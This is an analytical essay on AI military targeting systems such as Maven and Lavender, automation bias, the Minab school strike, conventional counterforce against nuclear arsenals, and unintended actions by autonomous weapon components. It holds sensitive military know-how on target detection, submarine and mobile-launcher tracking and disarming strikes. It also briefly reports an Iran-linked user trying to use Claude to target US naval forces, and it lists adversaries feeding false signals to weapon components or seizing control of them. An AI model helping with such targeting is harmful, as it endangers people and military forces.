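Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when its targets are rare. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 vehicles in a region are missile launchers. A detector catches 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags 2% of the other vehicles. It raises 95 correct alerts and 198 false ones, because 2% of 9,900 is 198. The chance that a flagged vehicle is really a launcher is therefore:

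P(launcher | alert) = 95 / (95 + 198) ≈ 32%

Two out of three of the detector's alerts are wrong, but an officer who hears that it is "95% accurate" may expect nearly every alert to be right.

A second sensor can change this result dramatically. The table assumes that it has the same error rates as the first.

| Rule for raising an alert | Launchers flagged | Other vehicles flagged | Alerts that are right |
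|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| Both sensors agree, with independent errors | 90 | 4 | 96% |
| Either sensor raises an alert, with independent errors | Nearly 100 | 392 | 20% |
| Both sensors agree, but half of the false alarms fool both | 90 | About 100 | 47% |

Requiring both sensors to agree nearly eliminates false alarms but raises the number of missed launchers from five to about ten. A commander who fears a nuclear attack might consider that too many and act on an alert from either sensor, which would put almost 400 ordinary vehicles on the target list.

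The gain also depends on the sensors making different mistakes. A camera and a radar may both mistake a good decoy for a launcher. Two analysts who consult the same outdated database do not provide independent checks either, however carefully they work.

Good intelligence can help as much as a second sensor. If analysts have reason to search only 500 vehicles near a missile base, and 80 of those are launchers, the original detector flags 76 launchers and about eight other vehicles. About nine out of ten alerts are then correct, using the same software.

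### Maven and its counterparts

The US military's main AI targeting system, the Maven Smart System, began in 2017 as Project Maven, a programme to search drone footage with computer vision. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after employee protests, and the data-analysis company Palantir took over. Maven now generates targets, matches weapons to them and assesses damage, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026). *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) notes that the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record" in March 2026, a status meant to secure its funding.

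The fullest official description of Maven comes from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who told a Palantir conference in March that it had replaced "eight or nine systems" with one display (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Maven combines radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications, identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike, and proposes a direction of attack and a munition. A commander can go from target to attack by clicking on a screen.

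Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Recognition software has improved since then, so these figures probably understate what Maven can do now. They also don't show how many of its alerts were false, because a single accuracy figure combines missed targets with objects wrongly flagged as targets.

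The best-known Israeli systems are the Gospel, which suggests buildings to attack, and Lavender, which reportedly rates people as potential targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said in 2023 that the army had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that a new system had produced 100 a day during the 2021 fighting. His figures don't include an error rate.

Most of what the public knows about the Israeli army's Lavender system comes from an investigation that +972 Magazine and Local Call published in April 2024. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told the outlets that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. They said staff had checked a sample of several hundred and found about 90% of the identifications correct. The army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was a militant.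 It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

The 10% error in the officers' account is the share of marked people whom Lavender marked wrongly, which would be about 3,700 of the 37,000 on the reported list if the sample was representative. Responsible Statecraft calls this a "false positive rate", but that term means the share of all the civilians Lavender rated whom it wrongly marked. In a population of more than two million, a 10% false positive rate could mean about 200,000 people, far more than were on the list. Some of the people marked correctly may have been militants of little importance, since a correct identification did not establish what a person was doing at the time.

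Ukraine's Delta system combines drone video, satellite images and soldiers' reports on a shared map. The defence ministry says a related AI platform, Avengers, detects up to 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week, though many of these must be repeated sightings of the same vehicles. Matviyuk, of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. His estimate concerns small drones near the front, where both armies hide everything they can.

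Reuters reported in 2025 that researchers at Xi'an Technological University in China had built a planning system on the commercial language model DeepSeek. The researchers said it assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours to do the same. Their claim is only about speed, so it doesn't establish whether the assessments were right. No public evidence shows that Chinese forces use the system in operations.

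### AI in the 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, confirmed within days that it was using a range of AI tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The command reported striking 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and by 8 April the White House counted more than 13,000.

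Officials have said little about what the tools did. In a video on 11 March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI sifted large amounts of data and that "humans will always make final decisions" about what to shoot. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* notes that he did not name any system. In April he repeated that humans were always in the loop, according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*.

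In June, in a lawsuit about a data centre's gas turbines, Stanley stated under oath that Maven had enabled American forces to use more than 2,000 munitions on 2,000 targets within 96 hours. He also said that Grok, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was in use within Maven. The headline of the Express Tribune's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* (2026) goes further than the testimony quoted in the article, because Stanley did not say that Grok had helped with those 2,000 targets.

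The same article reports that the government acknowledged in March that its forces were still using Claude, Anthropic's language model, in the war. The government had ended its contracts with Anthropic weeks earlier. Anthropic had refused to allow its models to be used for fully automated strikes or mass surveillance of Americans.

Information about what Claude did comes mostly from anonymous sources. The Washington Post, quoted by Reece (2026), cited two people as saying that Maven, "powered by Claude", suggested hundreds of targets before the war, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Defense One's analysis describes Claude as an interface that helps people use Maven's other parts, many of which are older than language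 models.

These accounts are compatible if Maven produced the suggestions and Claude helped staff search and organise them. They do not support The Decoder's stronger claim that Claude and Maven suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. That number matches Central Command's count of targets struck, and planners may have chosen many of those months or years earlier. The Post's story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also cites five unnamed people who said Israeli forces were using Maven.

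Anthropic disclosed that an Iran-linked user had tried to use Claude, its commercial AI model, to target American naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*.

### Does human approval make a recommendation safe?

Cooper says that people make the final decision, but this is a safeguard only to the extent that they can notice a bad recommendation. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to monitor gauges in a simple flight simulator. Students without an automated aid missed 3% of the events they were supposed to report, while those with a usually reliable aid missed 41% of the events it failed to point out. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the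 time, even though the instruments in front of them were correct.

In a 2024 study, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a military task, identifying aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to rely on it too much, while those with no experience tended to distrust it. More knowledge reduced the excess trust. This suggests that training can help, but the participants were members of the public rather than trained targeting officers, and no one's life was at stake.

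A bad recommendation is harder to challenge when the software does not show the reasons for it. An officer who sees only a score of 0.87 cannot tell whether the software responded to a launcher or to the patch of concrete where launchers usually park. Adding an explanation may not solve this, because Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's answer whether or not it was correct.

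Time pressure leaves less opportunity to look for errors. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that a soldier using Maven could sign off on 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it, which cuts the average time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. The officers who described Lavender said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that the person was male. This check would miss a male aid worker wrongly marked as a militant. Israel's stated rules required a more thorough check, but outsiders cannot establish how often officers followed them.

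Even when a human approves every strike, a hurried review can let through far more wrong targets than a careful one. In the earlier example, the detector produced 95 correct alerts and 198 false ones. Suppose a careful reviewer rejects 80% of the false alarms and mistakenly rejects 5% of the launchers. That reviewer approves 90 launchers and 40 other vehicles, so 31% of the approved targets are wrong. A hurried reviewer who accepts every launcher but rejects only 20% of the false alarms approves 95 launchers and 158 other vehicles, so 62% are wrong.

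The worst known targeting error of the Iran war shows another limit. On the first day, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a neighbouring Iranian military base, and American databases still listed it as a military site. The Decoder reports that an analyst had noticed the change in 2019, but that nobody saw the analyst's note because the relevant systems were not linked.

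American officials told The New York Times in March that the error behind the strike on an Iranian school was "unlikely to have been the result of new technology", and the sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. But in September Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had found several causes, including outdated intelligence, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. Erfan (2026) summarises the investigation in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* and writes that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence.

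That finding is narrower than Erfan's headline. People had failed to update the database, and others apparently assumed the software would detect the error. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. The company has since added a function that checks for inconsistencies human reviewers missed. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, and the administration had not directly accepted blame by July, according to an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

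Reviewers might not have saved the school even with more time if they had used it to reread the same record. Semafor notes that without comparing old and new satellite photographs, they had little reason to doubt that the area was military. A different kind of check, such as a review by a civilian-harm specialist with access to recent images, could have helped. But the Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian-protection team from ten people to one, Erfan reports, and none of its specialists reviewed the site. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, found that the Pentagon had also developed an AI assistant to speed up this work.

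No autonomous component chose the school, so the strike was not an unintended autonomous action. The same kind of database error could still lead to inadvertent escalation between nuclear powers if it caused both the software and the officer approving the strike to misidentify an early-warning radar as an ordinary air-defence radar.

### The case for AI targeting

Supporters argue first that AI speeds up targeting. Cooper said AI could do in seconds work that took hours or days, letting commanders act before an opponent can react. The evidence for faster staff work is strong. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that an American unit using Maven needed about 20 people for targeting work that had required more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison relies on the unit's own exercises, but even a much smaller reduction in staff would be substantial.

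It is harder to show that faster targeting produces better results in war. Ten days into the Iran campaign, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said Iranian drone attacks had fallen by 83% and ballistic missile attacks by 90%. Rapid strikes on launch sites plausibly contributed, but the figures do not separate the effect of AI from the effects of the aircraft and missiles used, or of any Iranian decision to save ammunition.

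The early success did not end the war either. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Iran was still attacking American forces in the region nine months later. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". This criticizes the strategy more than the software, which largely did what its designers intended.

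Supporters also say that AI will notice threats that people miss. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 case that supports this claim in a narrow sense. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, most surveillance was focused on his compound. Maven detected an approaching vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his account. If it is true, Maven detected a real vehicle and people mistook it for a threat.

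The most important humanitarian argument for using AI is that it could lead to fewer wrong targets. Software does not get tired, and it can compare every proposed target with a no-strike list or new satellite images. At Minab, automatically comparing images might have revealed the school's painted walls and football pitch. This is a good reason to build such checks, but it does not show that existing systems have made strikes safer.

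The available field figures weakly suggest the opposite. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, compared the two years before Maven was introduced in Somalia in December 2017 with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results, which Shabibi reported for The Intercept. Alleged American strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. Deaths per strike rose from about 0.39 to 0.52, so the increase in strikes does not explain the whole rise in deaths.

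President Trump had also loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia shortly before Maven arrived, which could account for the rest. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so researchers cannot compare strikes with and without AI under the same rules.

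## Whether non-nuclear weapons could disarm a nuclear-armed state

A disarming strike aims to destroy so much of an opponent's nuclear force that whatever survives cannot do unacceptable damage. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, lists what an attacker would have to do almost simultaneously. It must destroy every missile silo, destroy any nuclear bombers before they take off, find and destroy the mobile launchers and submarines, and intercept any missiles that get away. It must also prevent launch on warning, in which a government fires its missiles after its sensors detect an attack but before the attack lands.

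Pimpale adds a political obstacle, the nuclear taboo, which is leaders' deep reluctance to use nuclear weapons. An attacker with only conventional weapons would not face this obstacle, so Futter and Zala think a non-nuclear strike could tempt leaders who would never order a nuclear one.

### The arithmetic of survival

Suppose an opponent has 100 nuclear targets and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. Five targets survive on average. The chance that none survives is:

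0.95^100 ≈ 0.6%

For an even chance of destroying all 100 targets, the attacker needs a success rate of 0.5^(1/100), or about 99.3%, against each one. The table gives the required rate for other numbers of targets.

| Targets | Average survivors at 95% | Chance that none survives at 95% | Success rate per target for a 50% chance of total success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 60% | 93.3% |
| 50 | 2.5 | 8% | 98.6% |
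| 100 | 5 | 0.6% | 99.3% |
| 500 | 25 | Practically zero | 99.9% |

Firing two missiles at each of the 100 targets raises the chance of destroying all of them to 78%, if all failures are independent. But the second missile only makes up for a fault in the first, so if a launcher has moved, both will miss it.

Many failures would affect several targets at once, because the attacker's weapons share software, maps and satellites. Suppose the attacker's plan is equally likely to be good or bad. A good plan destroys each target 99.9% of the time and a bad one 90.1% of the time. The average is still 95%, so five of the 100 targets would still be expected to survive. But the chance that none survives rises from 0.6% to about 45%, and the chance that ten or more survive rises from about 3% to 27%. Correlation therefore makes both complete success and serious failure more likely. As with a left-of-launch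 operation, the attacker cannot rehearse on the real targets, so it cannot know beforehand which kind of plan it has.

Missile defence could stop a few missiles that survived the strike. Pimpale's longer essay puts the chance of a hit at 55% for each of the 44 American homeland interceptors. If five single-warhead missiles survived and the defenders fired eight interceptors at each, they would have about a 99% chance of stopping all five, assuming independent failures and no decoys. A surviving submarine would be much harder to defend against. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. If each interceptor targeted a different warhead, the 44 interceptors would stop about 24.

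### Operation Spider's Web

Operation Spider's Web is the clearest real case of conventional weapons destroying part of a major power's nuclear force. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked at least four Russian airbases with 117 drones launched from containers near the runways, according to Reuters' *Analysis-Satellite imagery shows Ukraine attack destroyed and damaged Russian bombers* (2025). One of the bases, Belaya in Siberia, is about 4,500 kilometres from Ukraine.

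The part AI played is uncertain. Euromaidan Press' *Satellite images reveal wreckage of Russian strategic bombers* calls the drones "AI-powered". But The Kyiv Independent's *Destroyed Russian bombers seen in first satellite images after Ukrainian drone strike* (2025) reports that President Volodymyr Zelensky said the operation had used 117 drones "with a corresponding number of drone operators". Grosswald's *The Deep Rear Is Dead*, published by a small defence site, describes software that recognised the bombers' silhouettes, mobile-phone links to the pilots, and autonomous modes that reduced the effect of delays on those links. These accounts are consistent if people flew the drones and software helped them aim, but they do not show that any drone chose a bomber by itself.

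Estimates of the damage differ by a factor of two or more. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft and disabled 34% of the cruise-missile carriers at Russia's main bases, which matches SIPRI's figure of around a third. Ukrainian officials later said that Ukraine had destroyed "at least 13" aircraft, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?*. American officials estimated that Ukraine had hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed 10 or 11, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb destroyed fewer Russian bombers than claimed* (2025).

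A reasonable working estimate is therefore that Russia lost 10 to 13 nuclear-capable bombers, though some of these counts may include other aircraft. An early imagery count, which National Security Journal attributes to Radio Free Europe, was slightly higher, with 11 bombers destroyed at Belaya and four more destroyed or damaged at Olenya in the Arctic.

Analysts disagree partly because a drone can hit an aircraft without destroying it. Video showed drones landing on two Tu-22M3 bombers at Olenya, but Janes, the defence intelligence company, lists both only as possibly damaged. The percentages also depend on which aircraft analysts include. The Carnegie Endowment counted at least seven destroyed Tu-95MS bombers. That is about 13% of the 52 in service, an estimate that the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* describes as very uncertain. The association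 found no evidence that Ukraine had destroyed any Tu-160s, Russia's other long-range nuclear bomber.

Bombers parked in the open are the easiest nuclear targets. Commercial satellites can photograph them, they cannot move without a crew, and a small explosive charge can ignite their fuel. Missile silos and submarines on patrol are harder targets, because silos have thick concrete and steel lids and the submarines' positions are not known. When Ukraine attacked Russia's bombers with drones, it also had complete surprise and, by some accounts, 18 months to prepare. Even by its own count, Ukraine made about one hit for every three drones and left most of the bomber force intact.

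Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. The Carnegie Endowment concluded that attacks of this kind within a local conventional war will not provoke a nuclear response from Moscow. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one case, in which Russia's silos, mobile missiles and submarines were never in danger.

### Silos

*Masters of the Air* (Plesch and Galileo, 2024) makes the broadest case for conventional counterforce. It examines whether existing US and allied aircraft, missiles and defences could destroy the strategic nuclear forces of Russia and China, and calls the evidence "compelling – if not conclusive". It rejects four common objections: that conventional weapons are too slow, that radars would detect them, that they cannot break hardened concrete, and that defences could not stop the missiles that escaped the strike. One of its examples is Rapid Dragon, a system that lets ordinary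 cargo planes drop pallets of JASSM cruise missiles and so greatly increases the number of aircraft that could take part in a strike.

Plesch and Galileo's replies on speed and detection depend on each other. A silo crew can launch within minutes of an order, so an attacker can use missiles that take an hour to arrive only if nobody detects them. The missiles must also arrive almost together, because the first explosion would alert every other crew. Plesch and Galileo argue that Russian and Chinese radars are weak against stealthy weapons. Those radars may miss a few missiles, but hiding hundreds of them and the aircraft that carry them would be much harder.

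Modern conventional missiles can break concrete, but they have to hit a silo almost directly to destroy it. The single-shot formula gives a 99.3% chance of a kill when the lethal radius is about 2.7 times the weapon's CEP. Plesch and Galileo themselves class some of Russia's silos and mobile missiles as "hard to reach".

They suggest that Western leaders might order such a strike if they thought nuclear war was imminent. By then, Russia would probably have moved its launchers out of their garrisons and sent more submarines to sea, so the leaders would be most tempted to attack when success was least likely.

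### Mobile launchers

Pimpale notes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons in peacetime, where a surprise attack could hit them. Once the launchers disperse, the attacker has to track all of them. A nuclear attacker that doesn't know exactly where a launcher is can bombard the whole area where it might be, and Winter-Levy says most unclassified studies assume this method. A conventional attacker cannot do this because it would need too many warheads. If a conventional warhead destroys a launcher within 10 metres and a nuclear one within a kilometre, it takes about 10,000 conventional warheads to cover the same area as one nuclear warhead.

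Satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) estimates that these conditions hold about 30% of the time over land. In the year of weather data it uses for four American submarine and bomber bases, cameras could have observed all four at once for only 64 hours.

Radar works at night and through cloud, but constant coverage takes many satellites. Fetter and Sankaran cite a 2007 Congressional Budget Office estimate that 21 large radar satellites could image a given area 20% to 40% of the time. Raising that to 75% would have required 88 satellites at about $1 billion each. Companies now build small radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million, but each surveys only about a hundredth as much ground. Matching the 88 large satellites would take about 8,800 small ones and cost $44 billion to $88 billion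 before launch. The cost of coverage has therefore fallen much less than the price of a satellite.

Software must then tell launchers from other vehicles. AI is well suited to this, and Winter-Levy accepts that it could greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search. The defender can respond by disguising launchers. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile that would fit inside a vehicle that looked identical to a common lorry. Fetter and Sankaran say that no one could have picked it out among hundreds of thousands of real lorries, even with the best satellite images. A defender can also keep its best deceptions out of peacetime exercises, so that the attacker's software has no examples of them to learn from.

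Other countermeasures are cheaper still. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who spoke alongside Winter-Levy, mentioned decoy vehicles and netting over roads. Thomas MacDonald's doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, found that low-cost countermeasures made radar satellites unlikely to seriously threaten mobile missiles. *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (MacDonald, 2023) argued that earlier studies had "vastly" underestimated the difficulty of tracking them because they assumed launcher crews would operate badly. That assumption may still hold for crews that are tired, poorly trained or slow to leave their garrisons.

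### Submarines

Seawater blocks radar and most light, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. Pimpale proposes finding submarines with radar satellites that detect their wakes and with lasers that can reach 200 metres down in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines.

Missile submarines can avoid being detected by their wakes if they patrol slowly and deep. According to Fetter and Sankaran, a shallow, fast submarine raises surface waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a satellite might detect only if its operators already knew where to look. A submarine travelling at 5 knots (about 9 kilometres an hour) at a depth of 100 metres raises no detectable waves.

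In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. American submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. Russian and Chinese submarines are easier to detect, so they stay in "bastions", waters close to home that aircraft, ships and mines protect. Stefanick argues that new sensors will help defenders more than attackers, because a navy can install and maintain them far more easily near its own coast than near an opponent's. The United States also has fewer attack submarines to send into the bastions, with 50 in 2022, down from 96 in 1985.

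There is some historical evidence that submarines can be vulnerable. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. Submarines could become similarly vulnerable again, but to carry out a disarming strike, an attacker would need to locate every submarine at once and be confident that it had.

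### Warning, launch orders and interceptors

An attacker could also try to stop surviving missiles from launching by disabling nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the system that warns of attack and carries orders to nuclear forces. Winter-Levy considers cyber operations the most plausible way AI might help an attacker disable NC3. Even a short delay in the opponent's response might give the attacker time to hit more launchers.

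However, the American NC3 system has more than 150 parts, and some countries have prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions for that event. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", which was designed to trigger retaliation if it detected signs that the leadership had been destroyed. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, warn that more states might adopt such systems if AI threatened their arsenals, which would raise the risk of an accidental launch. New technology can also protect command links in safer ways. Fetter and Sankaran expect large networks of small satellites to make warning and communications harder to destroy.

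Pimpale's main argument is that AI could make it affordable for an attacker to defend itself against retaliation. Much of the price of satellites and interceptors pays for design, testing and paperwork, and AI might cut the total cost by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so the attacker cannot afford the defense. It could afford the defense if AI reduced the interceptor's price to $100,000.

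This comparison leaves out the number of interceptors an orbital defence needs, which is about 450 for each additional missile launched from the same site, by the earlier Golden Dome estimate. At $100,000 each, those interceptors would cost $45 million to counter a $1 million missile. Real intercontinental missiles cost tens of millions of dollars, which would make the costs more even, but the state launching them could also add cheap decoys. Ground-based defences don't need hundreds of interceptors per missile to make up for orbital motion, but they would still have to deal with decoys.

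Pimpale is also describing a nuclear first strike, in which accurate low-yield warheads destroy the silos. The essay is therefore evidence that AI might make hidden forces easier to find and retaliation easier to stop, but not that conventional warheads could destroy the silos.

In *The End of MAD?*, an introduction to a set of studies of these technologies, Glaser (2025) concludes that American prospects for limiting the damage from retaliation are "poor and declining". Glaser notes that tens or low hundreds of warheads could do catastrophic, perhaps society-destroying, damage, so a state with a large arsenal can lose most of its weapons and still deter an attack. Winter-Levy and Lalwani reach a similar conclusion, arguing that the defender can respond to each advance, often with simple equipment.

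The disagreement is largely about time. Pimpale thinks a country with a large AI lead could break out in two to five years and keep improving its weapons faster than its rival could adapt. Lalwani accepts that a very rapid advance in AI "could really change the calculus". The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026 show how suddenly AI can produce a result that matters for security. But an attacker would still have to build and launch thousands of satellites and interceptors, which its rivals would notice.

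### Small arsenals

A small arsenal is easier to eliminate because the attacker has fewer weapons to destroy. Lieber and Press (2017) argued that better accuracy and sensors were making disarming strikes easier at the same time as arsenals were shrinking. Futter and Zala name North Korea as the kind of state most exposed in the near term. If it had only ten launchers and an attacker could destroy each with 95% probability, the chance of destroying all ten would be 60%. That is a hundred times the chance of destroying all of 100 targets, but it leaves a 40% chance that at least one launcher survives to fire at Seoul, Tokyo or an American base.

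Achieving 95% would also be difficult. North Korea can hide launchers in tunnels and build decoys, and the Scud hunt of 1991 produced no confirmed kills. Conventional weapons could probably destroy a large part of such an arsenal under good conditions, but nobody could promise to destroy all of it.

How a state bases its weapons can matter more than how many it has. Britain has far fewer warheads than Russia and relies entirely on submarines. An attacker would have to find the one on patrol, and good intelligence about fixed bases would not help.

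### Why a strike that would fail still shapes policy

Futter and Zala wrote in 2021 that a disarming strike using only non-nuclear weapons was "not yet technically feasible" and might never become so. Later evidence supports them for large arsenals. They also argued that the prospect of such a strike would shape policy anyway. A new missile or submarine takes years to build, so governments must plan against what a rival might have by then. Futter and Zala quote Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary in the 1960s, who recalled deciding what to build against Soviet forces "that we believed might exist tomorrow".

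Attackers and defenders also need different levels of confidence before they act. An attacker with a 10% chance of complete success would be reckless to strike, but a government facing a 10% chance of losing its whole deterrent has good reason to build more weapons. China is a likely example. The Carnegie Endowment's *Impact on Strategic Stability* (2018) reported that some Chinese strategists feared the United States could destroy China's small arsenal in a first strike. Plesch and Galileo cite a 2024 American threat assessment that named this fear as a motive for China's nuclear build-up.

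Horowitz (2026) argues that governments confident in their second-strike capability are less likely to adopt AI in ways that allow escalation at machine speed. A state that fears being disarmed could therefore automate more of its response, even if its rival's weapons could not actually disarm it.

Futter and Zala describe four ways the competition could develop:

- *Arms racing*: states answer non-nuclear threats with more and better nuclear weapons, as well as with non-nuclear weapons of their own.
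- *Advantage for one state*: one power, most likely the United States, gains a lead that puts its rivals' second strikes in doubt, perhaps only for a short time.
- *Restraint*: governments limit the most dangerous systems through treaties or shared rules, and nuclear weapons stay central.
- *Non-nuclear stability*: conventional forces balance each other and nuclear weapons lose their value, which might even lead to disarmament.

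Events up to late 2026 most resemble arms racing, which Futter and Zala also thought most likely. Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, China and Russia are all trying to upgrade their arsenals and deploy more strategic warheads. Long-range missiles have spread to many states without nuclear weapons, and Golden Dome has given Russia and China a new reason to worry about their ability to retaliate.

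There is much less evidence for the other three paths. American superiority in stealth and sensors has not put Russia's second strike in serious doubt. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026. A Royal Australian Air Force digest suggests that AI-assisted conventional strikes could create stability through "mutually assured debilitation", but no nuclear power has given up its arsenal in favour of such weapons.

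Non-nuclear weapons are only one cause of the nuclear build-up. Governments also want to replace ageing missiles, match each other's warheads and gain prestige. China's expansion is the strongest evidence for Futter and Zala's explanation, but even China fears a first strike with American nuclear weapons as well as conventional ones.

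## How autonomous components act outside their commands

A weapon does not have to threaten a whole arsenal to cause a nuclear crisis. A single missile that hits the wrong radar might be enough, and software that selects targets could choose that radar without anyone ordering it to. Such unintended actions have six main causes:

- *Misrecognition*: in unfamiliar conditions, software labels a harmless object as a target and the weapon attacks it.
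- *Omission*: an instruction leaves out something the commander took for granted, and the component follows it literally.
- *Stale orders*: the component loses its link, the situation changes, and it carries out its last order anyway.
- *Interaction*: automated systems respond to each other and produce a result that none of their owners wanted.
- *Deception or takeover*: an opponent feeds the component false signals or gains control of it.
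- *Spread*: malicious code copies itself to machines that its authors did not mean to attack.

None of these causes requires a machine to have an aim of its own. Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, define autonomy as a machine's ability to execute tasks without human input, and a drone can do that while following its program exactly. A system with its own aim would pursue it in many situations and might work around people who tried to stop it. Investigators traced the accidents described here to faulty labels, orders, links or code, and none of the accidents involved such behavior. Researchers have looked for independent aims mainly in experiments on frontier AI models.

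### Misrecognition and the loss of a British Tornado

Recognition software is most likely to fail when it processes something its designers did not plan for. A sensor records an unusual shape or flight path, the software assigns the closest label it has, and that label triggers a rule or prompts a crew to act.

Early on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the Patriot's software identified anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, partly by their flight path. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many missiles of this type available worldwide. The Tornado's path matched them when it began its descent towards its base.

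The jet carried a device that should have identified it as friendly by answering a coded radio signal, but the device had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the jet's crew did not know about. The battery could not try the simpler code that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded it. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had a poor picture of the air traffic around them. They had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and they fired. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

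The shootdown falls just outside the definition of an unintended autonomous action because a crew approved the launch. Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the Patriot, doubts that such approval means much, and writes in *Patriot Wars* that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

Investigators could read the Patriot's criteria and see that they were too broad. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) points out that a similar mistake can now be in an AI model's training data and weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. No single line of a neural network defines an anti-radiation missile, so the error would be much harder to find before an accident.

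### Instructions that leave something out

A component can recognise everything correctly and still do the wrong thing. If a commander tells a group of drones to destroy every active radar in an area, they may attack the radar at a civilian airport. The commander would have expected an officer to spare it without being told.

In the second Patriot shootdown, in early April 2003, a launcher fired after an order that the officer had meant only as an instruction to prepare. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, which let people check again before anything fired, but they left the software in automatic mode. Hawley recounts that electromagnetic interference then caused a radar to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". In automatic mode, a ready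 launcher fires at any missile the software has selected for engagement, and the first available launcher did so. As the interceptor neared the expected meeting point, it switched on its own seeker, which found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a missile, and the pilot was killed.

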